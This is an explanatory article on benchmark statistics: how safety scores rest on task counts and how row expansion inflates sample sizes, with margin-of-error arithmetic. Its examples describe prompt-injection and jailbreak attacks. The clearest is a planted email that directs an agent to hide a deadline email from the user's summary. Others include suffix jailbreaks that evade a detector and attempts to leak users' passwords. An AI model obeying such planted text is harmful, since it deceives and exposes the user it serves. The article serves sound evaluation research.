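# How many independent tasks a safety benchmark score rests on: task counts, row expansion and held-out splits

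## What a safety benchmark reports and how its error is estimated

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that evaluators run on an AI model to measure how often it does something harmful, such as helping with a crime or leaking its user's data. Evaluators usually report the result as a single percentage. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, companies consult them before buying one, and researchers use them to tell whether a defence works. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a call for comments from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes automated benchmarks as a common measurement tool, particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. It adds that consistent practices for such evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

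The simplest test problem is a harmful request. An evaluator asks the model for help building a phishing website (a fake page that tricks people into entering their passwords) and records whether the model helps or refuses. Evaluators may also add a line telling the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here's", or write the request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into an unreadable string of characters. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give both as examples of a jailbreak, an attempt by the user to make a model do what its developers did not intend. The industry consortium MLCommons tested 39 models, and all scored worse under attack than without it.

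Other benchmarks test agents, which are models that can use tools to read a mailbox, edit files or click through a website. Here the user is innocent, and the attack arrives in the material the agent reads. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also uses the name agent hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email that instructs the agent to mark another email, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys and its summary gives the user no hint of what happened.

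### Tasks, rows and attack success rates

The email scenario is one *task*, meaning a separately written problem or scenario before anyone varies it. Tasks take work to write. Dziemian and colleagues prepared 41 for a public competition, and each needed a harmless job for the agent, a place where an attacker could plausibly put text, a harmful action for the attacker to aim for, and criteria for success.

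A *row* is one scored run of a task, with a given model, condition, attack and repeat. The *attack* is the text or method the attacker uses to try to cause the harmful result, such as the wording of the instruction in the marketing email. A *condition* is a setting that the evaluator varies while keeping the task the same, such as a defence or the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). Evaluators repeat runs because models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same input can lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

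A benchmark can have far more rows than tasks. In the competition, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts at 41 scenarios, not counting the duplicates that the organisers removed. *INFUSE* (2026), a more recent prompt-injection benchmark, bases its per-task results on 26,220 attack runs over 19 models, with 314 to 742 runs per task. Dividing the total by the runs per task gives between 36 and 83 tasks.

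The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked rows in which the attacker achieves the goal. In the competition, it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some developers publish the opposite measure, a harmless rate, for which higher is better.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that many jailbreak studies instead give a method credit for a harmful request if at least one of many tries works. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the same model and request can yield a score of 1% or 98% depending on how successes are counted. The number 392 comes from a real comparison, in which a jailbreak method with 392 tries at each request scored 89% and a rival with one try scored 31%. Here the attack success rate always means the per-row share, with each row counting once.

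A benchmark also needs a way to decide whether each row is a success. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a prompt-injection benchmark from ETH Zurich, uses a small program for each attacker goal to check the state of the mailbox, calendar or bank account after the run. It doesn't use a language model as judge because the text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Many benchmarks do use a language model, though, and its mistakes can distort the score. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's outputs correctly. The judge overcounts successes for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

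The tasks can also be flawed. The same researchers looked at the ten requests under "political activities" in an earlier collection of supposedly harmful requests, and found only one that would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Running more rows doesn't reduce either problem, and the standard error, explained below, doesn't account for them.

### A running example

An invented benchmark will make the counting concrete. Its authors have written 30 tasks, each an office errand for an email agent with a spot in the mailbox for a planted instruction. They test 5 models under 3 conditions (no defence, a warning in the system prompt, and a filter on incoming text). They use 5 attacks and run every combination 4 times:

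30 tasks × 5 models × 3 conditions × 5 attacks × 4 repeats = 9,000 rows

Each model therefore has 1,800 rows, with 60 (3 × 5 × 4) from each task. The tasks are also split into a training set, a development set for choosing among attacks and defences, and a test set reserved for the final figure.

| | Tasks | Rows per model | Rows for all 5 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole benchmark | 30 | 1,800 | 9,000 |
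| Training set | 18 | 1,080 | 5,400 |
| Development set | 6 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Test set | 6 | 360 | 1,800 |

Testing one model on all 30 tasks produces 1,800 rows, and so does testing five models on the 6 test tasks. A reader who knows only the row count can't tell which of the two a result came from.

### From a score to its margin of error

Suppose the attacks succeed in 20% of one model's 1,800 rows. That figure is exact for those rows, but most readers want to know how often attacks would succeed against the model on tasks of this sort, including tasks nobody wrote. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) proposes treating the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a very large unseen supply of questions. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), calls this supply a "question universe". The observed average is then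 an estimate of the average over the whole supply, and another draw would have given a somewhat different number.

The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, due to sampling. For yes/no scores it takes only a few steps to work out. Write 1 for a row in which the attack succeeds and 0 for a row in which it fails, and let p be the true success rate. A row then lies 1 − p above the average with probability p, and p below the average with probability 1 − p. Its variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is

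p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Now take the average of n rows. Its variance is the sum of the n single variances, plus a term for every pair of rows whose results tend to go together, all divided by n². If the rows are independent, so that one result gives no information about another, the pair terms are zero. What remains is n × p(1 − p)/n², or p(1 − p)/n, and the standard error is the square root:

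SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Nobody knows the true p, so in practice the observed rate takes its place.

With many independent rows, the average is approximately normally distributed, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors (SE) of the true value about 95% of the time. The *95% confidence interval* is therefore the estimate plus or minus 1.96 × SE. If evaluators repeated the benchmark many times with fresh draws of rows, about 95 in 100 of their intervals would contain the true value.

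For the model in the example, p(1 − p) is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Dividing by 1,800 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0094, or 0.94 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±1.8 points, for an interval of 18.2% to 21.8%. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of n, halving it would take four times as many rows.

Published margins often come from this same calculation. Debenedetti and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 20.03% (±3.13) for Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, over 629 test cases. Putting 20.03% and n = 629 into the formula gives the same 3.13 margin. Their calculation therefore treats the 629 cases as independent, although they pair 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals.

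The formula can also be used to estimate the number of independent tasks when a developer reports a margin without a count. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (the document on testing that accompanies a model's release) lists an appropriate-response rate of 60% (± 14%) for longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt. If that margin is a 95% interval, it corresponds to about 47 independent conversations. A test in the same document with 300 harmful single-message requests about elections has a harmless rate of 99.67% (± 0.66%). Its margin is smaller partly because it has more prompts and partly because p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero as the rate nears 0% or 100%.

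### The condition behind the formula

This arithmetic assumes that the rows are independent, but in the running example they very likely are not. The model's 1,800 rows come from 30 tasks, and the 60 rows of each task share a mailbox, a user request and an attacker's goal. A model that resists the attack in one row will therefore probably resist it in most of the task's other rows. Miller warns evaluators against pooling repeated answers to the same question, because those answers are not independent draws. If all 60 rows of a task always came out alike, the 1,800 rows would carry no more information than 30, and the margin would be about ±14 points instead of ±1.8. Real benchmarks presumably lie between these two extremes.

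NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces a guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, lists unstated assumptions of this kind among the gaps that can make benchmark results hard to interpret. It also lists error margins that misstate the real uncertainty.

To judge how far to trust a result such as "20% attack success over 9,000 rows", and whether the margin around it should be two points or fifteen, a reader needs to know how many tasks it rests on and, just as importantly, whether someone chose it after the fact. For instance, they may have tried eight defences on the same tasks and published only the best result. The standard error doesn't account for that selection.

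## How a few tasks become thousands of rows

In the running example, each task accounts for 300 of the 9,000 rows, although the authors wrote it only once. *Row expansion* means producing many rows from one task in this way, by varying the model, condition, attack, wording or repeat. If every task goes through every combination, the row count is a product:

rows = tasks × models × conditions × attacks × wordings × repeats

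The running example has one wording per task, so the wording factor is 1. If some attacks suit only some tasks, the row count is found by adding up the combinations that evaluators ran on each task, instead of multiplying the factors.

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested whether models obey an instruction less readily when it is given as a picture of text. They wrote 21 pairs of conflicting instructions, such as a request for a sentence about a cat and a request for a sentence about a dog, and gave the model one as text and the other as an image. Swapping which instruction was the image, and which came first, gave four arrangements of each pair. They ran each arrangement five times, so each model answered 21 × 4 × 5 = 420 queries. Testing six models produced 2,520 rows from the same 21 pairs.

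### Why evaluators multiply rows

Evaluators usually have a good reason to turn one task into several rows. Running several models on the same tasks makes the comparison fair, since no model gets an easier set. With agents, evaluators may also vary the program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In *SkillSafetyBench*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran nine combinations of program and model on 155 test cases, for a total of 1,395 runs. Attacks on one model, GLM-5.1, succeeded in 50.3% of cases when it ran in Codex and in 33.5% when it ran in Claude Code, so a single score for GLM-5.1 would have hidden a large difference.

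To find out whether a defence works, evaluators need to run the same tasks with and without it, which doubles the rows. Zhang and colleagues, for example, propose a defence that turns all untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, and they ran each of their fixed attacks with and without the defence.

Evaluators vary the attack because one wording may fail where another would work, and a real attacker would try both. They often use attack templates, which are fixed messages with a gap for the attacker's goal, so one template can be reused for every task. In the running example, evaluators could add 360 rows per model (30 tasks × 3 conditions × 4 repeats) by writing a sixth template.

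Paraphrases guard against results that depend on one phrasing. Bias tests can multiply wordings much faster by filling slots in a sentence. For example, an invented test with 12 sentence frames, each with a slot for one of 20 nationalities and a slot for one of 10 occupations, has 2,400 prompts. The slots are useful because if only the nationality changes, a consistent change in the answers must come from the nationality. But the 2,400 prompts cover only the 12 situations that the frames describe.

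Repeats help average out the randomness in a model's output. Evaluators also use them to imitate an attacker who gets several tries. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, gave an automated attacker ten tries at each of 1,024 examples and counted an example as broken if any try worked. The resulting percentage is out of 1,024 examples but rests on up to 10,240 attempts. Two language models then each judged every apparent success three times, and the researchers accepted it only if all six verdicts were yes. Repeated judging can make the scoring more reliable, but it adds no rows, because all six verdicts describe the same run.

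Row counts grow fastest when evaluators cross two lists. They write a list of user requests and a list of attacker goals, and a program pairs every request with every goal. Ten requests and ten goals make 100 pairs from 20 pieces of writing. Doubling both lists makes 400 pairs from 40 pieces. Crossing is useful because an attack might work while an agent summarises a calendar but fail while it pays a bill, and evaluators can test both cases without writing out each combination.

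### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a crossed benchmark, which pairs user tasks with attacker goals. Its first version, from 2024, had 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals divided among four suites. Debenedetti and colleagues paired each task with every goal in the same suite, which gave 629 pairs. Pairing across suites as well would have given 2,619, but a goal such as sending money to the attacker makes sense only where the agent has banking tools.

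Version 1.2.1 has 949. Peng and colleagues list 560 pairs for Workspace (email, calendar and cloud files), 144 for Banking, 140 for Travel and 105 for Slack, a workplace messaging service. Dividing by the number of user tasks in each suite gives the number of attacker goals:

| Suite | User tasks | Goals in 2024 | Pairs in 2024 | Goals in v1.2.1 | Pairs in v1.2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
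| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 14 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 9 | 144 |
| All | 97 | 27 | 629 | 35 | 949 |

Version 1.2.1 has 35 attacker goals, and all of the growth comes from eight new ones in Workspace. Each new goal is paired with 40 user tasks, which added 320 pairs. The number of written items rose by about 6% (from 124 to 132), while the number of pairs rose by 51%. At least some of the new goals came from the US government. The catalogue entry *agentdojo inspect* describes a government-modified copy of AgentDojo with new Workspace goals about stealing data in bulk, and the original project later adopted those goals.

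The crossing also determines how much each suite counts towards the overall score. Workspace now supplies 59% of the pairs, up from 38%. When Peng and colleagues ran an undefended model, Qwen3.6-27B, attacks succeeded in 11.8% of Workspace pairs, 39.6% of Banking pairs, 42.1% of Travel pairs and 67.6% of Slack pairs. The overall rate was 26.7%, but it would have been 40.3% if each suite had counted equally. Both figures are correct, but Workspace's 59% weight comes from the lengths of the task lists, not from an estimate of how much of agents' work involves email and calendars.

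The count also depends on which version of AgentDojo is used. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluations, has a version of Debenedetti and colleagues' benchmark that lists 20 Slack user tasks, while the original has 21. By default, it also replaces the Workspace suite with a larger one that has 42 user tasks and 15 goals. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same suite would give a little over 1,000 pairs.

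Other researchers multiply the pairs again. Zhang and colleagues took 130 pairs from version 1.2.1 and ran each with seven attack templates, which gave 910 trials per model with the untrusted content as text and another 910 with it as an image, or 18,200 trials over ten models. But they report success rates as shares of the 130 pairs, counting a pair as broken if at least one of the seven templates worked. The 0.8% they give for GPT-5.5 with text is therefore a single pair. Like other scores that count any success among several attempts, these rates can't be compared with the share of the 910 trials that succeeded.

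### AgentHarm

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests from its own user. It has ten base tasks in each of 11 categories, including fraud, harassment and cybercrime. The researchers had people write all 110 by hand after finding that tasks generated with language models were unrealistic, and a second person reviewed each one.

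The benchmark's 440 tasks are these 110 in four versions. One version spells out the request in detail and another leaves some details out, which makes the job harder. Each of these also comes with a hint that names the tool the agent should use first, which makes it easier:

110 base tasks × 2 levels of detail × 2 hint settings = 440

The versions differ in difficulty, and comparing them could show whether an agent fails at a harmful job because it refuses or because it can't work out the steps. They don't add harmful scenarios. Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their "110 base and 440 augmented tasks" with the 10 to 30 tasks of benchmarks that cover a single field, but 110 is the right number for comparing coverage. Likewise, the 264 tasks in the public test set correspond to 66 base tasks if all four versions of a task stay together.

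Every harmful task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, such as reporting a lost passport to a consulate instead of ordering a fake one. People rewrote the harmless tasks individually, but those tasks measure whether the agent is competent at that kind of job, so they count toward a separate score and do not increase the number of tasks behind the harm score.

### SkillSafetyBench

Jin and colleagues made 155 attacked cases for SkillSafetyBench from 47 user tasks in an existing benchmark called SkillsBench, an average of 3.3 cases per task. The agents being tested use skills, which are packages of instructions and files that explain how to do a certain kind of job. The user's request is harmless, and the attack is in the skill or in the files around it.

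The researchers matched each attack to a task that could plausibly carry it, whereas AgentDojo used a program to pair every task with every attack. For instance, a task that builds a web chart suits an attack through the code that loads the page, and a task that checks citations suits a poisoned reference list. Each case has its own program to check whether the attack worked, and three experts reviewed all the cases, so a case took far more new work than an AgentDojo pair. But cases from the same user task still share a job and probably many of their files, so the fairest description is 155 attacks on 47 user tasks.

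### When a variation counts as a new task

Defining a task as a separately written problem settles most cases. For the rest, it helps to ask whether evaluators could make the same change to every other task by following a rule. If they could, the change is a factor, like the model or the attack template, and the number of tasks stays the same. If someone had to invent a new request, goal or setting, the result is a new task, even if it closely resembles existing ones. Tasks built from the same template, source or environment form a *task family*, and their results tend to be correlated.

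Translation follows a rule, so it doesn't create a new task, but it can change the result a great deal. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that detect jailbreaks from a model's internal activity, and one of the twelve jailbreak families in its data uses Zulu. A detector called MTK, set to raise false alarms on about 5% of ordinary prompts, caught 75.2% of the Zulu prompts when it monitored Llama 3 but only 3.4% when it monitored Llama 2. An English-only benchmark could not have revealed this gap, so running translations is useful. But a request for a phishing website in 20 languages is still one task with 20 wordings. A translation does create a new task if the translator has to invent new content, for example to make a tax scam fit another country's tax system.

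A new attacker goal in the same inbox is harder to classify. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) used the 16 user tasks of AgentDojo's Banking suite to try to make the agent email personal data to an attacker, with four versions of this goal that differed in the data requested. The attack succeeded in 93% of cases against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the attacker asked for the account balance and address. When the attacker asked for the password alone, the success rate was zero for every model except Llama 4.

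By the rule above, these look like four wordings of one goal, with a slot for the data. Yet an evaluator who had tested only one version might have reported either 93% or 0%, depending on the version. The rule is therefore a guide to how much someone wrote, but only roughly to how much the rows have in common. Goals that differ in substance, such as deleting a file and sending money, should count as new tasks in the same family. In a crossed design, it is best to report both lists. This experiment has 64 pairs for each model, from 16 user tasks and four versions of one goal. For one version, the researchers also counted how often the password itself leaked, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo was in 3 of the 16 user tasks (18.75%).

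The opposite case is a new environment with the same goal. Zhang and colleagues built such a benchmark, DirectInject, from four documents (an article, a code snippet, a résumé and an email) and 14 attacker goals, each to make the model call a certain tool. Pairing every document with every goal gives 56 combinations, and seven templates turn these into 392 trials per model for each form of input. A new document has to be written, along with questions for the user to ask about it, so pairing it with an old goal makes a new task. But that task belongs to two families, one of all tasks with the same goal and one of all tasks with the same document. The 392 trials provide little evidence about how attacks fare across documents in general, because they use only four documents.

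### One request in 500 jailbreaks

Sometimes a dataset has far fewer tasks than rows, and the only way to tell is to read the texts. Tehabsim and colleagues found such a case in the jailbreak data released with the MTK detector. Each text in the family labelled SAA is a harmful request followed by a suffix, a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. The released texts share one underlying request and differ mainly in the suffix, so an evaluation on 500 of them has 500 rows but only one task.

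To find out whether this mattered, the researchers combined the same kind of attack with 850 different harmful requests, drawn from two existing collections of 520 and 330. They then compared the share of attacks that MTK caught on four models:

| Model monitored | Released texts (1 request) | New texts (850 requests) | New texts without the suffix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 11.4% | 11.2% | 93.5% |
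| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.7% | 96.9% |
| Mistral | 100% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Vicuna | 2.6% | 1.8% | 6.7% |

The first two columns are almost the same, so here the single request gave about the right answer. The last column suggests the reason, at least for the two Llama models, is that MTK misses these attacks because of the suffix, whatever the request. No amount of data with one request could have established this. But the one-request data made the detector look better than it was on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.851 for Llama 3 and from 0.850 to 0.745 for Vicuna.

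The new set is also narrow, because all 850 of its requests use one method of attack. Its results support a conclusion about many requests under that method, but provide little evidence about other jailbreaks. The list of twelve jailbreak families is also less varied than its length suggests. Three of the families use the same technique, persuasive paraphrasing, with a different language model doing the paraphrasing in each. Together they contain 100 prompts, but the technique gets a quarter of the weight in an average over the twelve families.

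### Counting the tasks behind a score

A reader can start counting the tasks behind a published score by listing the factors and multiplying them. In the running example, the product matches the row count. A mismatch means that something is missing from the list. For AgentDojo, 97 × 27 is 2,619, far more than the 629 rows, because the benchmark crosses tasks only within suites. In other cases, the evaluators may have left out failed runs or tried attacks on only some of the tasks.

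A reported percentage is a second way to check the number of items, because a share of n items must be a multiple of 1/n. Zhang and colleagues also pooled the attacks found by two automated methods and by human experts, and describe the success rates as shares of 45 Banking pairs. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 with text is 97.6%, which matches 41 out of 42 but no whole number out of 45. The rates for three other models also fit 42, the number of pairs human experts attacked, so the real denominator for those four models was probably 42.

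The next step is to separate what someone wrote for one task from what the evaluators applied to all of them. In the running example, the five models, three conditions and four repeats apply to every task. The five attacks do too, because although people had to write them, each is a template that can be filled in with any of the 30 goals. This leaves 30 errands, each with its own mailbox and attacker's goal. If the benchmark instead crossed six errands with five goals in one mailbox, it would still have 9,000 rows, but the lists of errands and goals would hold 11 items in total.

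The next step is to look for templates and sources shared among the remaining tasks. Identifiers can help, such as the AgentHarm label 42-2, which apparently means the second version of base task 42. Without such labels, reading a few dozen tasks side by side should reveal a common request or a sentence template with slots. If the 30 errands used only six mailboxes, with five errands in each, the accurate description would be 30 tasks in six families.

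It's also worth checking whether the tasks come from another benchmark, as those in SkillSafetyBench do. The studies by Peng et al., Zhang et al. and Alizadeh et al. all use AgentDojo tasks, so if they all found that a defence worked, that would be weaker evidence than the same finding from three studies with separate tasks.

Finally, a paper should report the task count beside the row count, for the part of the benchmark that produced the score. For one model in the running example, that would be "20% attack success (30 tasks, 1,800 rows: 3 conditions × 5 attacks × 4 repeats per task)". If the score comes from the test set alone, the paper should give "6 tasks, 360 rows", even if the full benchmark has 9,000 rows.

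## What population of tasks a score speaks for

A score of "20% attack success (30 tasks, 1,800 rows)" can mean that attacks succeed 20% of the time on these 30 tasks, or about 20% of the time on tasks like these, including the many that nobody has written. The estimate is the same either way, but the margin of error can be very different.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark. The same distinction applies to an attack success rate, with tasks in place of questions.

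### One task, 10,000 runs

Suppose the evaluators keep only one of the 30 errands and run it 10,000 times, with one model, one attack and no defence. The attack succeeds 2,000 times. The standard error is √(0.16/10,000), or 0.4 percentage points, so the success rate on this errand is 20% ± 0.8 percentage points, and another 10,000 runs would hardly change that estimate.

The runs provide almost no information about other errands. Suppose the attack works 20% of the time on one errand in ten, and the evaluators picked one of those. If the attack always works on the rest, the average over all errands is 92%. If it never works on them, the average is 2%. The 10,000 rows would look the same in both cases. The evaluators also cannot calculate a margin of error for errands in general, because the usual estimate of the variance between tasks divides by the number of tasks minus one, which is zero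 here.

### Two margins for one average

With 30 tasks, evaluators can estimate both margins, and how far apart they are depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The table gives three ways for one model to reach 20%, treating the 60 rows of each task as plain repeats to keep the arithmetic simple:

| True success rates on the 30 tasks | 95% margin for benchmark accuracy | 95% margin for generalized accuracy |
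| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% on every task | ±1.8 points | ±1.8 points |
| 40% on 15 tasks, 0% on 15 | ±1.6 points | ±7.3 points |
| 100% on 6 tasks, 0% on 24 | 0 | ±14.3 points |

The margin for benchmark accuracy includes only the randomness left when the model repeats the same 30 tasks. The margin for generalized accuracy also includes the variance between the tasks' success rates, divided by 30. In the last row, every rerun of the benchmark would give exactly 20%, but a different set of 30 errands could easily give 10% or 30%. The ordinary formula with n = 1,800 gives ±1.8 in all three cases, which in the last row is too wide for benchmark accuracy and far too narrow for generalized accuracy.

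Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake and overstate a score's uncertainty. A common method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by √n to get the standard error. NIST tried this on GPQA-Diamond, a set of biology, physics and chemistry questions, and found that the resulting intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. The method counts differences between questions as error, even though the questions are fixed when measuring benchmark accuracy. NIST also points out that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

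Two sets of questions with the same average score can have different margins of error. A group of models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether logical statements are valid. NIST found that results on Penguins were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. With equal numbers of questions and many repeats, Penguins would therefore have a narrower margin of error for benchmark accuracy but a wider one for generalized accuracy.

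### The argument for counting tasks

People who want safety scores to have the wider margin rely on a short argument:

1. Readers take a safety score to describe cases that are not in the benchmark.
2. Those cases differ from one another about as much as the benchmark's tasks do.
3. So the variation between tasks belongs in the margin of error.

Premise 1 is true of most people who use these scores. A company choosing an email agent will never receive the 30 planted emails in the running example, because its attackers will write their own. NIST observes that evaluators also often treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set. The main exceptions, discussed below, are engineers who only want to know whether a model has changed.

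There is good evidence that tasks differ a lot, as premise 2 requires. For example, Peng and colleagues found wide gaps between AgentDojo's suites. It is harder to know whether unseen cases differ by the same amount, and the answer depends on which unseen cases the reader means.

*Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models protect a user from scams when the user is looking for a home online. It has 20 scenario families, each with its own property, organisation and application process. Each family has 15 versions, which combine five conditions (one honest and four fraudulent) with three styles of wording, from suspicious to reassuring. Running the resulting 300 cases on five models, once turn by turn and once as a finished transcript, gave 3,000 evaluations. The share of scams in which a model intervened ranged from 0% to 96.3%.

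Xu and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so a rerun on the same 300 cases should give nearly the same scores. A margin of error for other housing scams has to reflect the differences among the 20 families. Because all 300 cases are about housing, they can't be used to calculate a margin for investment or romance scams. Xu and colleagues also built a small set of job-search scams, which is a more direct way to see whether their categories carried over.

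If both premises hold, another team writing 30 errands of the same sort would get a different average, and the size of the difference depends on how much errands vary. Rerunning the original 30 can't reduce that variation, which, as Miller notes, is a property of the whole supply of questions. Evaluators can reduce its effect on the average only by sampling more questions.

### Clark and the words in psychology experiments

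Psychologists had the same dispute fifty years ago. Suppose 40 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and the verbs take longer. Psychologists usually treated the people as a sample, allowing for the possibility that another 40 would read differently, but they treated the 40 words as the whole language. If a few awkward verbs caused the delay, it would not appear in an experiment with other verbs.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". In statistics, a factor is a fixed effect if the values in the data are the only ones of interest, and a random effect if they are a sample from a larger set. On his research page, *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, Clark describes the resulting claims as "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". He proposed a test called min F′, which compares the difference between nouns and verbs with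 the variation among both words and readers. In a benchmark, the tasks correspond to the words, and the repeats correspond roughly to the readers.

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments to measure the size of the problem. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation only among people, or only among words, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended. For a test with an intended rate of 5%, that means false positives in at least half of experiments where there is no real difference. They also found that Clark's remedy was very conservative when the words varied little, so it would miss real differences. Evaluators who count 1,800 rows from 30 tasks as only 30 observations make a similar error if all 30 tasks behave alike.

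Clark's critics also objected that experimenters don't choose words at random. Experimenters match the words, for example by pairing each noun with a verb of similar length and frequency, or show the same words in both conditions. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that careful matching removes much of the bias Clark had described. Evaluators do something similar when they run the same tasks with and without a defence, since a task that is easy to attack then raises the attack success rate in both conditions. But if the defence works on some tasks and not on others, matching doesn't remove that variation, and the average benefit still depends on which tasks are in the benchmark.

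The argument has since spread well beyond research on words. A blog post, *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, quotes and endorses a paper that attributes many of psychology's failed replications to researchers generalising further than their statistics allow.

### Tasks that nobody drew at random

The most serious objection to an interval for generalized accuracy is that the tasks are not a random sample from any population. Miller himself describes the supply of questions as "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". In practice, authors write the tasks that occur to them, drop those that don't work, and borrow from earlier benchmarks. Without random sampling, the 95% in a 95% interval has no literal meaning. Real attackers don't choose tasks at random either, because they look for the ones on which the attack works.

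When tasks are hand-picked rather than randomly sampled, the interval can't be read literally. But an evaluator who drops the interval for that reason can report only accuracy on the benchmark itself, because claims about other tasks also depend on the tasks being something like a sample. The interval is still useful for showing how much uncertainty there would be if the tasks were a random sample of similar tasks. Hand-picking usually adds further error in an unknown direction, although authors who deliberately spread their tasks over many situations may do better than a random draw. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) adds that even a result that holds for new benchmark-like tasks may not hold for all real-world uses.

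*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) works out when a sample needs this kind of adjustment. One example uses census data on 2.6 million Americans to estimate how much more people earn if they have attended college. Treating the people as independent gives a standard error of 0.0012, while grouping them by state gives 0.0269, more than 20 times as large. Many economists would report the larger figure, on the grounds that earnings are correlated within a state.

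Abadie and colleagues reject that reasoning. If researchers want a national average and draw people at random from the whole country, they don't need to group by state, however alike neighbours are, and doing so would make the interval too wide. Abadie and colleagues' framework includes two reasons to group. The first is that the population contains clusters that are missing from the sample (already given in an earlier version, Abadie, Athey and colleagues 2017). The second is that the treatment (here, college) goes to whole clusters or is more common in some than in others. The census data cover every state, so only the second reason applies, and Abadie and colleagues' method gives a standard error of 0.0035.

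In a benchmark, tasks take the place of states. Abadie and colleagues write q for the share of the tasks of interest that the benchmark includes, and their formula multiplies the extra variance from sampling whole clusters by 1 − q. If the 30 errands are the only tasks of interest, q is 1, the extra variance disappears, and only the margin for benchmark accuracy remains. If they represent a very large population of errands, q is close to 0 and the extra variance counts nearly in full.

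Some cases fall in between. Suppose a company's agent performs exactly 40 errands and the benchmark contains a random 30 of them. Then q is 0.75, and the variance from sampling tasks falls to a quarter. This would shrink the margin in the last row of the table above from about ±14 points to about ±7.

Evaluators can't estimate q from the benchmark's data, and Abadie and colleagues stress that this information must come from outside the sample. So checking whether rows of the same task are correlated isn't enough, and evaluators have to specify which tasks the score is supposed to cover. How they assign the treatment also matters. If they test a defence on 15 errands and no defence on the other 15, each errand gets only one setting, so they need to group by errand even if the score is meant to cover only those 30.

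### When a fixed set is enough

Software engineers run regression tests, which repeat the same checks after every change to catch anything that has become worse. A developer can use the 30 errands the same way. If attacks always succeeded on six errands before an update and always succeed on nine after it, the model has become worse on those errands, and the developer should look into it. The developer needs enough repeats to tell a real change from randomness, but the ±14 points for errands in general doesn't matter here because the developer isn't making a claim about unseen tasks.

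Hardy and colleagues show that a fixed set of tasks is enough to rank models when each task is equally hard for every model, because such a task changes all the scores together and leaves their order alone. But if one model resists attacks in calendar errands and another resists them in payment errands, their ranking depends on how many errands of each type the benchmark includes. That ranking is correct for the benchmark's 30 tasks but may reverse on a new set of 30.

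*Position* (Oh, 2026), a paper about "state of the art" claims, examines how often a higher average rests on this kind of uneven lead. It compares pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards and applies three checks. The winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks, lead on average by more than 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, and stay ahead no matter which 20% of the tasks are removed. The share of pairs that failed at least one check ranged from 39% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, to 75% on a forecasting benchmark, and was above half on six of the ten leaderboards. None of the ten is about safety, but safety benchmarks average over tasks in the same way.

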